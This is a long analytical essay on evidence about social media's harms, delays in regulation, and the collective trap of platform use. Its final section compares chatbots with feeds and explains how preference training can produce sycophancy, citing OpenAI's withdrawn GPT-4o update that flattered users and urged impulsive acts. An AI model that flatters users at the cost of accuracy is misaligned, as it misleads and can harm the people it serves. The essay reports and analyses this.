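On 14 September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), which described about three years of the company's internal research. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another presentation, 13 percent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 6 percent of American ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram.

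The month before, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn had asked Facebook for its research on young people's mental health. The company sent six pages that included none of its own studies, which it called confidential.

Facebook argued that the Journal had misread weak data. The company's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* says that the question about Instagram's effect on body image went only to people who had reported a body image problem in the past 30 days, and that fewer than 150 teenage girls answered it. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, added that 22 percent of these girls said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other eleven issues in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

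Independent researchers agreed that Facebook's data was weak. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) reported that the figures on suicidal thoughts came from 16 people out of more than 2,500. Teenagers' own opinions are also a poor guide to whether social media causes harm. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers say social media harms them when asked, but that studies comparing their use with objective measures find little or no connection.

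If, as Facebook argued, these surveys are too weak to show that Instagram harms teenagers, they are also too weak to show that it helps them, yet Raychoudhury used them to argue that it does. Facebook also had better data. Wells and colleagues describe 2021 surveys of tens of thousands of people that matched each person's answers with records of what they had seen on Instagram. The two slide presentations that Facebook released covered smaller, earlier studies.

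Meta also ran an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026). The public learned of the study only in November 2025, from court filings. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. People who leave a platform know they have left, so they may report feeling better because they expect to. But every deactivation experiment has this problem, including those Meta has helped publish.

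#### What independent studies found

Facebook opened to one US college after another between 2004 and 2006. For *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used a national survey of students' health to compare colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that were still waiting for it. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations where Facebook had arrived. The economists estimated that this was about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and thought the most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

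This design avoids the problem of withdrawal experiments, because these students had never used Facebook before. But Facebook was very different then. Students used it on computers, and for nearly all of that period it had no central feed, so engagement-based ranking can't have caused the effect. College students are also several years older than the girls in Instagram's surveys.

The 2020 deactivation experiments also measured mood and found very small improvements. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations.

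#### The dispute between Haidt and the sceptics

Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, argues that the evidence of harm to teenagers is now strong. Some of it is testimony from young people, their parents and company staff. The rest is academic research:

- In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, the heaviest users of social media (at least five hours a day) met the criteria for depression about twice as often as those who used it for under an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65.
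- Studies that follow teenagers over time find that heavier use predicts later depression.
- A review of 32 experiments found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety.
- In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, young people's mental health got worse as fast internet arrived.

Each kind of study has a known weakness. Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones more, which would explain the British result even if phones did no harm. The experiments mostly involved young adults for a week or two. Fast internet brings games, pornography and late nights as well as Instagram. Haidt replies that studies with different weaknesses all reach the same conclusion, which is a reasonable argument as long as the weaknesses don't bias the results in the same direction. Several do, since worried participants and unhappy heavy users would both make social media look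 worse than it is.

Odgers describes decades of research on young people and media as "mostly null". One of her studies, of about 2,100 adolescents, found almost no link between digital technology and well-being. Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, found that 43 percent of young people in a nationally representative survey felt better after using social media when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, while 17 percent felt worse. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, go further and describe a "misunderstanding of social media harms". They blame flaws in the research and want scientists to fix these flaws before studies of AI and children repeat them.

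Much of the disagreement is about whether averages hide harm. Haidt argues that they do when researchers combine teenage girls with adults, or social media with email. Rideout partly agrees. Her research suggests that social media affects a small group of severely depressed teenagers much more than other teenagers, both for better and for worse. But researchers who test many subgroups or many outcomes can find an effect by chance.

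The effect of deactivating Instagram came mainly from women under 25, as Haidt would expect. But the effect of deactivating Facebook came mainly from people over 35, which Haidt's account doesn't predict. Allcott and colleagues call both analyses exploratory.

The evidence that social media has a small average effect on adults' mental health is stronger than the evidence that it caused the rise in teenage depression. Short experiments could miss a larger effect on whole schools or friendship groups, as they could with polarization. Knowledge about mental health came late, and researchers still disagree about whether social media caused serious harm.

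### Why outsiders were slow

#### Companies held the data

The psychologist Andrew Przybylski, one of the sceptics who wrote with Mansfield, complained to Wells and colleagues that people talk about Instagram as if it were a drug, "but we can't study the active ingredient". Haidt, who is on the other side of the debate, has the same complaint. In January 2020, two months after Instagram's researchers had shared their survey internally, he visited Facebook to discuss teenagers' mental health. Nobody there suggested that the company had research showing a problem.

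*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology is unusual because only platforms can see what their users see. Climate scientists, by contrast, could measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies. The platforms' own researchers generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish.

Outsiders did once have some access. In the mid-2010s most platforms let researchers download data through an interface for outside software. They began to close these interfaces after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic's app. So the companies had a real privacy reason for the first restrictions. The later ones are harder to justify this way:

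- In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University. Volunteers had installed the team's browser extension, which recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook cited privacy. (Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that it sued the team, but it sent a legal demand and cut off access without suing.)
- In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its interface. It told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.
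- In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading. In 2018 the company had told the public that it was using CrowdTangle with partners to track harmful posts in Myanmar.

Even the data access that outside researchers once had would not have revealed most of what the leaks did. It showed what people posted, but very little about what they saw or why. A researcher could have found extremist groups in Germany, for instance, but could not have learned that 64 percent of their new members joined through Facebook's recommendations.

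Cooperating with a company can also be slow. Researchers in Social Science One, a programme for sharing Facebook data, waited almost two years to get the data. After writing several papers, they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings Facebook had identified.

#### Industry paid for much of the research

Companies can also influence what outsiders find without anyone faking a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a company can publish its favourable studies and withhold the others, or fund academics who already prefer questions that suit it. For example, a company that pays for research on why users share false stories gets honest work that draws attention away from how it ranks posts.

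They also compare how strictly Meta's studies tested for benefits and for harms. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. A Meta study of benefits to well-being used a looser limit of 10 percent. The 2020 election studies used the 5 percent limit and corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. In one of them, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The probability of getting a result that large by chance was 1.5 percent before the correction and 7.6 percent after it. The study therefore reported no significant effect, although the result would have been significant under the 10 percent limit.

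The stricter rule is better, and in the election studies the academics, not Meta, had the final say. The comparison is a reason to be more skeptical of the benefits Meta has published than of the null results.

Nobody knows how much industry money has changed the conclusions of research on social media. Most of the direct evidence that funding biases results comes from research on tobacco, drugs and sugary drinks. Even counting the industry-funded studies is hard. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since a person may publish many papers or none, but they suggest that some researchers don't disclose the funding.

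#### Delay without secrecy

Secrecy doesn't explain all of the delay. The college study needed no confidential data from Facebook. It used only the dates when Facebook reached each college and an existing health survey. Students answered that survey in the 2000s, but the study wasn't published until 2022. Meta cooperated fully with the deactivation experiment, and estimates of the effect on mood still took almost five years to publish.

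Leaks have revealed some of what companies knew, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to learn about future harms. In a contribution to The Wall Street Journal's *How to Fix Social Media*, Meta argued that if people condemn companies for studying their own effects, "the natural response will be to stop". This argument is self-interested but may be correct. Four Meta employees have since told Congress that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality headsets, and that the company deleted evidence of harm. Meta says any deletions were to protect children's privacy.

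## Why laws and users responded late

When the Wall Street Journal published Facebook's internal research in September 2021, the US Congress had already been questioning the platforms for almost four years. Nine months earlier, the European Commission had proposed a law that covered their feeds. Company secrecy therefore explains only part of the delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | US Congress passes Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post |
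| 2009–2016 | Facebook, Twitter and Instagram introduce ranked feeds |
| June 2017 | Germany passes NetzDG, on the quick removal of illegal posts |
| October 2017 | First major US hearings on social media, about Russian interference in the 2016 election |
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg testifies to Congress |
| December 2020 | European Commission proposes the Digital Services Act |
| October 2022 | EU adopts the act |
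| August 2023 | The largest platforms must start to comply with it |
| October 2023 | Britain passes the Online Safety Act, whose main duties start in March and July 2025 |
| February 2024 | The Digital Services Act applies in full |
| October 2025 | A Dutch court orders Meta to change its feed settings |
| December 2025 | Australia bars under-16s from holding social media accounts |
| March 2026 | US juries find against Meta in New Mexico, and against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles |

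Most of these laws have little to do with ranking. The German and British ones deal mainly with illegal posts and with what children see. The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further by requiring large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the special duties of platforms that reach a tenth of the EU's population each month. These platforms must assess how their algorithms affect elections, public debate and mental health, among other things. They must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict what the user will like), such as a reverse-chronological feed.

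### How long the lag was

Facebook and Instagram already had a chronological feed when this duty took effect, but it was hard to find. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the apps also switched back to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and then sued Meta in Amsterdam. On 2 October the court ordered Meta to let users keep their choice of feed. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls the decision the first of its kind.

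The court gave Meta two weeks to comply. EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025) reports that Meta said this was impossible and won more time. Dutch users have had a lasting choice since 1 January 2026. Meta appealed anyway, but EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that it withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing.

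These dates make it possible to calculate the lag between ranked feeds and the law.

| Ranked feed | Years to the first binding rule (August 2023) | Years to the first court order (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, if ranking began in 2009 | 14 | 16 |
| Facebook, if ranking began in 2011 | 12 | 14 |
| Instagram, from March 2016 | 7.4 | 9.5 |

China acted earlier, requiring its own platforms from March 2022 to let users switch recommendations off, but Facebook and Instagram don't operate there. The lag is also shorter if measured from the first sign of harm. Facebook had evidence in autumn 2018 that its new ranking favoured angry posts. That was almost five years before the European rule and seven before the Dutch order.

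The order's effectiveness is doubtful, though. It gave users more control, as Bits of Freedom wanted. But the ranked feed is still available, and in Meta's 2020 experiment a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization. People who worry mainly about political hatred could reasonably say that an effective response still hasn't come.

### What the European Commission has enforced

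The Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. It opens an investigation, issues preliminary findings, lets the company reply and only then decides. In 2026 it reached the preliminary stage in three cases about the design of feeds:

- In February it found that TikTok's endless stream of videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reported.
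- In July it made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion, by the estimate of Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.
- In November it objected to the ranking itself. The more someone watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends, according to European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. TikTok rejected these findings too.

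By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision in any of the three. Its DSA fines were for other violations. It fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. Its fines over illegal products were €200 million for Temu, an online marketplace, and €550 million for AliExpress, the largest DSA fine up to July 2026, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). Temu's case comes closest to ranking, because the company must now examine whether its recommendations help to spread illegal goods, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports.

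The Commission has moved quickly once. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid people to watch videos, and the Commission opened a case within weeks. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and 105 days after the case opened it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The feature was new and TikTok could drop it easily, whereas infinite scroll is part of how the whole app works. This fits the pattern Collingridge described, in which a technology is easier to change before it becomes established.

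The three cases on feed design deal with compulsive use and mental health, not political hostility, although the DSA also covers harm to public debate.

### The addiction trials

In the United States, juries acted before Congress did. In a Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

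A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had sided with state prosecutors, finding that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. In the Los Angeles case, the judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that YouTube had argued it isn't a social media platform.

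Six million dollars is trivial for these companies, since Meta alone takes in that much revenue about every 16 minutes. The verdict matters because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion. But it is poor evidence on the scientific dispute, because the jury decided what happened to one person, and the average effect on everyone else could still be small.

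### Why the law took so long

Congress passed Section 230 eight years before Facebook existed, to protect websites that host other people's words. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that it protected Facebook even when the company's algorithms had recommended the posts in dispute. To get around this immunity, Kaley's lawyers challenged features that the companies had created themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The immunity resembles the defences that, in Ogburn's account, stopped injured factory workers from winning damages in court. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over records, such as those of Meta's Project Mercury experiment, so by blocking lawsuits the immunity kept company documents out of public view.

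American free-speech law is another obstacle, and Congress can't remove it by passing a law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as expression that the Constitution protects. The court left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, so lawmakers still don't know how far they may regulate engagement-based ranking. Concern about free speech also slowed Britain's law. In 2022 the government dropped a plan to make platforms deal with posts that were legal but harmful to adults.

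The parties in Washington also disagreed about what was wrong. In 2020 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden wanted to revoke Section 230, but Trump thought platforms removed too much, especially from conservatives, while Biden thought they left too many falsehoods up. In 2021 Texas and Florida, both under Republican control, passed laws to stop large platforms from removing certain political posts, while many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more. Because the two sides wanted opposite changes, their shared support for changing the law was of little use in passing a bill.

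Protecting children is easier to agree on, so it offers a better test of lobbying. In July 2024 the Senate passed a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it before that Congress ended. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying that year. Civil liberties groups and some Republican leaders also opposed the bill as a threat to free speech, and Meta lobbied on many other subjects, so it's unclear how much the company's spending contributed to the bill's failure.

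Disputed evidence gave legislators a more respectable reason to wait. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and teenagers' mental health. Australia banned accounts for under-16s despite this doubt. A medical journal's editorial on the ban is titled *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Governments evidently differ in how much proof they want, so scientific uncertainty can't fully explain the delay.

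Procedure adds years even when politicians agree. The DSA began to bind the largest platforms 32 months after it was proposed. The Commission opened its case on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024 and did not publish even preliminary findings until 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the problem had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Some of this time protects the accused company by letting it read the file and answer the charges.

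Almost five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the Dutch order, so procedure accounts for about a third of Facebook's 14-year lag, counted from 2011, and half of Instagram's. Before then, there was no European proposal on ranked feeds to delay. Immunity and the US Constitution can't explain those earlier years, because neither applies in Europe. The likelier explanation is that few politicians saw ranking as a problem before 2016, and outsiders had little data to show that it was one.

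### Why users stayed

Users who were unhappy with their feeds could have closed their accounts without waiting for a law, but billions of users kept theirs. An economist would usually infer that they value the service.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this inference with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student three things, with real money at stake:

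1. How much would you want for leaving the platform for four weeks while everyone else stays?
2. How much would you want if the other participating students at your university had been asked to leave too?
3. Would you want money, or would you give some up, to have all the participating students leave, including you?

TikTok users wanted to be paid $55 on average to leave the platform by themselves, and $39 if the other users had been asked to leave too. But they would have paid $24 to have everyone leave together. Instagram users wanted $47 and $37 in the same two cases, and would have paid $6 for everyone to leave. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave together.

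The answers are consistent because a user can be without TikTok in two ways, either when nobody on campus uses it or when the user leaves alone. If the first has a value of zero, and the average user would pay $24 to bring it about, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving alone is $55 worse than that, or −$79.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
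| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$79 | −$53 |

On these averages, each student is better off staying while the others stay, but would be better off still if they all left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. When they asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out. By contrast, students on average still wanted money to give up navigation apps together.

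The trap limits what revealed preferences can show, because no student acting alone can choose a campus without TikTok. It also gives companies a bad incentive. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, without improving the product.

The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. Only 57 percent of people who started the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People willing to leave for a month may like the platforms less than others do. The mass deactivation would also go ahead only if the study recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 percent. Students who thought it more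 likely were keener on a joint exit, which suggests that doubt about the offer led the study to understate the trap.

### Australia's attempt at a joint exit

A ban is one way out of such a trap because it should make everyone leave at once. Australia's ban took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and it doesn't punish children or parents.

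Three months later, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, according to the regulator's own evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share using social media at all fell only from 86 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. People can watch many videos without an account. A separate study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

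Most children who still had an account after Australia's social media ban didn't need to cheat. Half of them told the eSafety Commissioner that the platform hadn't yet asked their age, and another 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrong. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. The survey results and Meta's figure can both be true, since a child who loses one account can open another.

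Weak enforcement only partly explains why so few Australian teenagers complied with the social media ban. For *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed teenagers four months into the ban and found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. The teenagers said they would want two in three of their peers to comply before they did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. Two months later, compliance had dropped to about 5 percent, as one would expect if the first teenagers to leave came back because their peers had stayed.

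The ban had little measurable effect on wellbeing in its first months, and 65 percent of children thought it had made no difference to them. As an unwelcome side effect, the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 percent.

Norms did start to change, however. Before the ban, 85 percent of children agreed that most people their age used social media, and afterwards 74 percent did. The share who thought that children without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent. If fear of missing out keeps people on social media, these beliefs may matter more in the long run than the number of closed accounts. Britain, France, Spain and other countries were preparing similar laws before anyone could know the long-term effects.

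Adults and teenagers have also adapted without a law, though mostly by changing how they use platforms. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X had already chosen the chronological feed. The same year, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that teenagers spent more time there on private messages than on the main feed. A few friends can move a conversation into a group chat without needing everyone else to move at the same time.

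### The case for waiting

Some of the delay may have been wise. In 2018, many critics favoured making every feed chronological. If lawmakers had required this, the 2020 experiment on Facebook suggests that people would have seen fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy content, with no change in affective polarization. A law against echo chambers would also have had a weak basis, since the later Twitter data showed that the ranked feed was less one-sided than the chronological one.

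Early laws on content have gone wrong. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hateful posts, because the threat of fines would have led companies to delete lawful posts too. In 2018 the US Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking and created a new criminal offence. Three years later, Congress's auditors reported that prosecutors had used the offence only once, and that some sites had moved abroad, where evidence was harder to obtain.

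When the harm is in doubt, these examples justify patience about rules on what people may post or see. They don't justify the delay in Myanmar, where activists had described the danger to Facebook years before the killing. Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and the companies held most of the data needed for that. Lawmakers could have ordered them to share it with researchers without first settling whether feeds divide societies. The EU did so in the DSA, and part of X's €120 million fine was for obstructing that access. X is now asking a court to overturn the fine, with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

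## What chatbots share with engagement-driven platforms, and what they do not

Chatbots have no feed to rank, so anyone who expects them to repeat social media's harms must point to other shared features. In early 2024, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders named five in Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. ChatGPT carried no ads then, and much of their argument was prediction.

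### The five attributes in late 2026

Schneier and Sanders blame advertising for platforms putting engagement above everything else, and they expected AI companies to come under pressure to place ads in conversations. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, starting with American adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which also puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at 1.2 billion people.

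The two men worried that users wouldn't know whether a chatbot had mentioned a product because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads never influence answers, and that they are labeled, shown separately and kept away from topics such as health and politics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and has a language model nominate candidates. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users can't verify OpenAI's promise because they can't see how the company trains the model.

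Paid recommendations would be a different problem from the one feeds had, though. Facebook's income depended on use, and angry posts increased use without any advertiser asking for them. Ads below a chatbot's answers create a similar incentive to increase use, even if they never affect an answer, because every extra conversation is another place to show an ad. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping ads out of its chatbot, arguing that the most useful conversation may be a short one and that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has them.

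Anthropic sells a rival product, so it has an interest in saying this. But OpenAI's ads have expanded quickly. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let people chat with an advertiser's own bot after clicking an ad (announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it added a visual ad format.

OpenAI still earns little from ads. At the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. Meta takes in roughly $200 billion a year, nearly all of it from advertising.

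Surveillance has carried over more completely from social media to chatbots. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and posts in their feeds. Someone who talks to the chatbot about hiking should expect more hiking posts and groups, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. Meta said it would exclude subjects such as religion, health and political views. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users could not opt out. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organizations asked the US consumer protection regulator to suspend the practice.

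People can also reveal more about themselves to a chatbot than to a feed. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, points out that platforms have to infer people's wants from their behavior. For example, someone who looks at many pictures of dogs may have a dog and need a vet. Belli warns that people tell chatbots such things directly, along with their illnesses and secrets.

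Virality applies least to chatbots, since a private answer has no audience to spread it. Schneier and Sanders were mostly describing what AI does to existing platforms, such as a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that ChatGPT appeared to operate. Haidt and Schmidt had the same worry. It became more directly relevant in autumn 2025, when Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, wondered whether TikTok's model could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Reisman (2026), in *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human*, argues that AI is absorbing social media, so it no longer makes sense to treat them as separate problems. This is plainly right for AI video feeds, and the evidence on ranking applies to them without any analogy.

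Chatbots lock users in differently from social media. The students in the TikTok study stayed largely because other students stayed, but someone who is tired of ChatGPT can switch to a competitor without persuading any friends to move. People stay with a chatbot because of what it has stored about them. ChatGPT's memory feature carries details from one conversation into later ones, and a user who switches would have to supply them again. Schneier and Sanders want rules that let people take their data with them. Such rules should help more with chatbots than with social media, where a user who exports their photos still leaves their friends behind on the old platform.

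The essay also overstates the evidence for monopoly. It cites ChatGPT's growth and OpenAI's valuation, which show success but not monopoly. Facebook became hard to challenge because each new member made it more useful to the others, while a chatbot is not much more useful to someone whose friends also use it. But companies that already dominate social media can give their chatbots a large advantage. Roytburg (2025) noted that Meta has put its chatbot into Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and a pair of smart glasses.

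Of the five attributes, only advertising directly relates to why feeds promoted hostile posts, and it is still a minor source of chatbot revenue. The list also omits the closest technical similarity, which is how companies train the models.

### How ratings become habits

A newly built language model only continues text. Companies turn it into a chatbot by showing it good answers to imitate and then by preference training, which adjusts the model so that it gives more of the answers people approve of. In its standard form, preference training has four steps:

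1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate any answer.
4. The company trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he left his sister waiting at a station after an argument, and asks if he was wrong. A candid answer says he owes her an apology. A flattering one says his frustration was understandable and he was right to set a boundary. Of 100 people who compare the two, 60 prefer the flattering answer. (The numbers are invented.)

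The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and most reward models relate scores to choices like this:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

A 60 percent preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 in favour of flattery. Training then shifts the chatbot towards the higher score. A setting called β (beta) limits how far it can move from where it started, and in the ideal case

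new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(gap / β)

If the chatbot first gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1. The chatbot then flatters the man 98 percent of the time, even though 40 of the 100 people preferred candour. Real training stops short of this ideal and uses other signals too, but it pushes in the same direction, so a modest preference among raters can lead the chatbot to give the preferred answer almost every time.

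| | Feed ranking | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Clicks, replies, shares | Choices between answers, thumbs up or down |
| What the software predicts | How one particular reader will react | How people in general will rate an answer |
| What the prediction changes | The order of posts that others wrote | What the chatbot writes |
| Where approval and benefit separate | People reply to posts that anger them | People give high ratings to answers that take their side |

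The last row matters most. With a feed, what people do can differ from what they say they want, so the obvious fix is to ask them what they want. That helps much less with a chatbot. The man with the angry sister would probably say, sincerely, that he liked the flattering answer. His stated preference agrees with his behaviour, and both may be bad for him.

The Twitter audit ran into the same difficulty, since ranking tweets by readers' stated wishes did little to reduce attacks on their opponents.

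### The update OpenAI withdrew

Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

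OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added another signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

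The two answers about the sister show how that can happen. This time each answer has a score from the main signal and a predicted chance of a thumbs-up, again with invented numbers. The total is the main score plus a weight times the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs-up | Total if weight is 0.5 | Total if weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.5 | **0.95** | 1.2 |
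| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | **1.3** |

The candid answer wins when the weight on users' approval is below two thirds, and the flattering one wins when it is above. A chatbot can therefore become a flatterer without anyone intending it, if someone gives users' approval slightly too much weight, much as Twitter did with replies.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and it released the model on the strength of the users' reactions. A company that judges changes this way will tend to miss faults that users enjoy, such as sycophancy.

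By Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. On 2 May it published an explanation and promised to test for sycophancy and treat such faults as grounds for blocking a release. Facebook, by comparison, took about a year and a half to change even part of its 2018 ranking formula.

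The comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should. People noticed the change at once because it came overnight and was often absurd. A model that grew slightly more agreeable with each update might have drawn no complaints. The explanation for the change is also OpenAI's own early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal from the update, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

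### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is common among chatbots, and GPT-4o was an extreme case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 11,587 requests and statements to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

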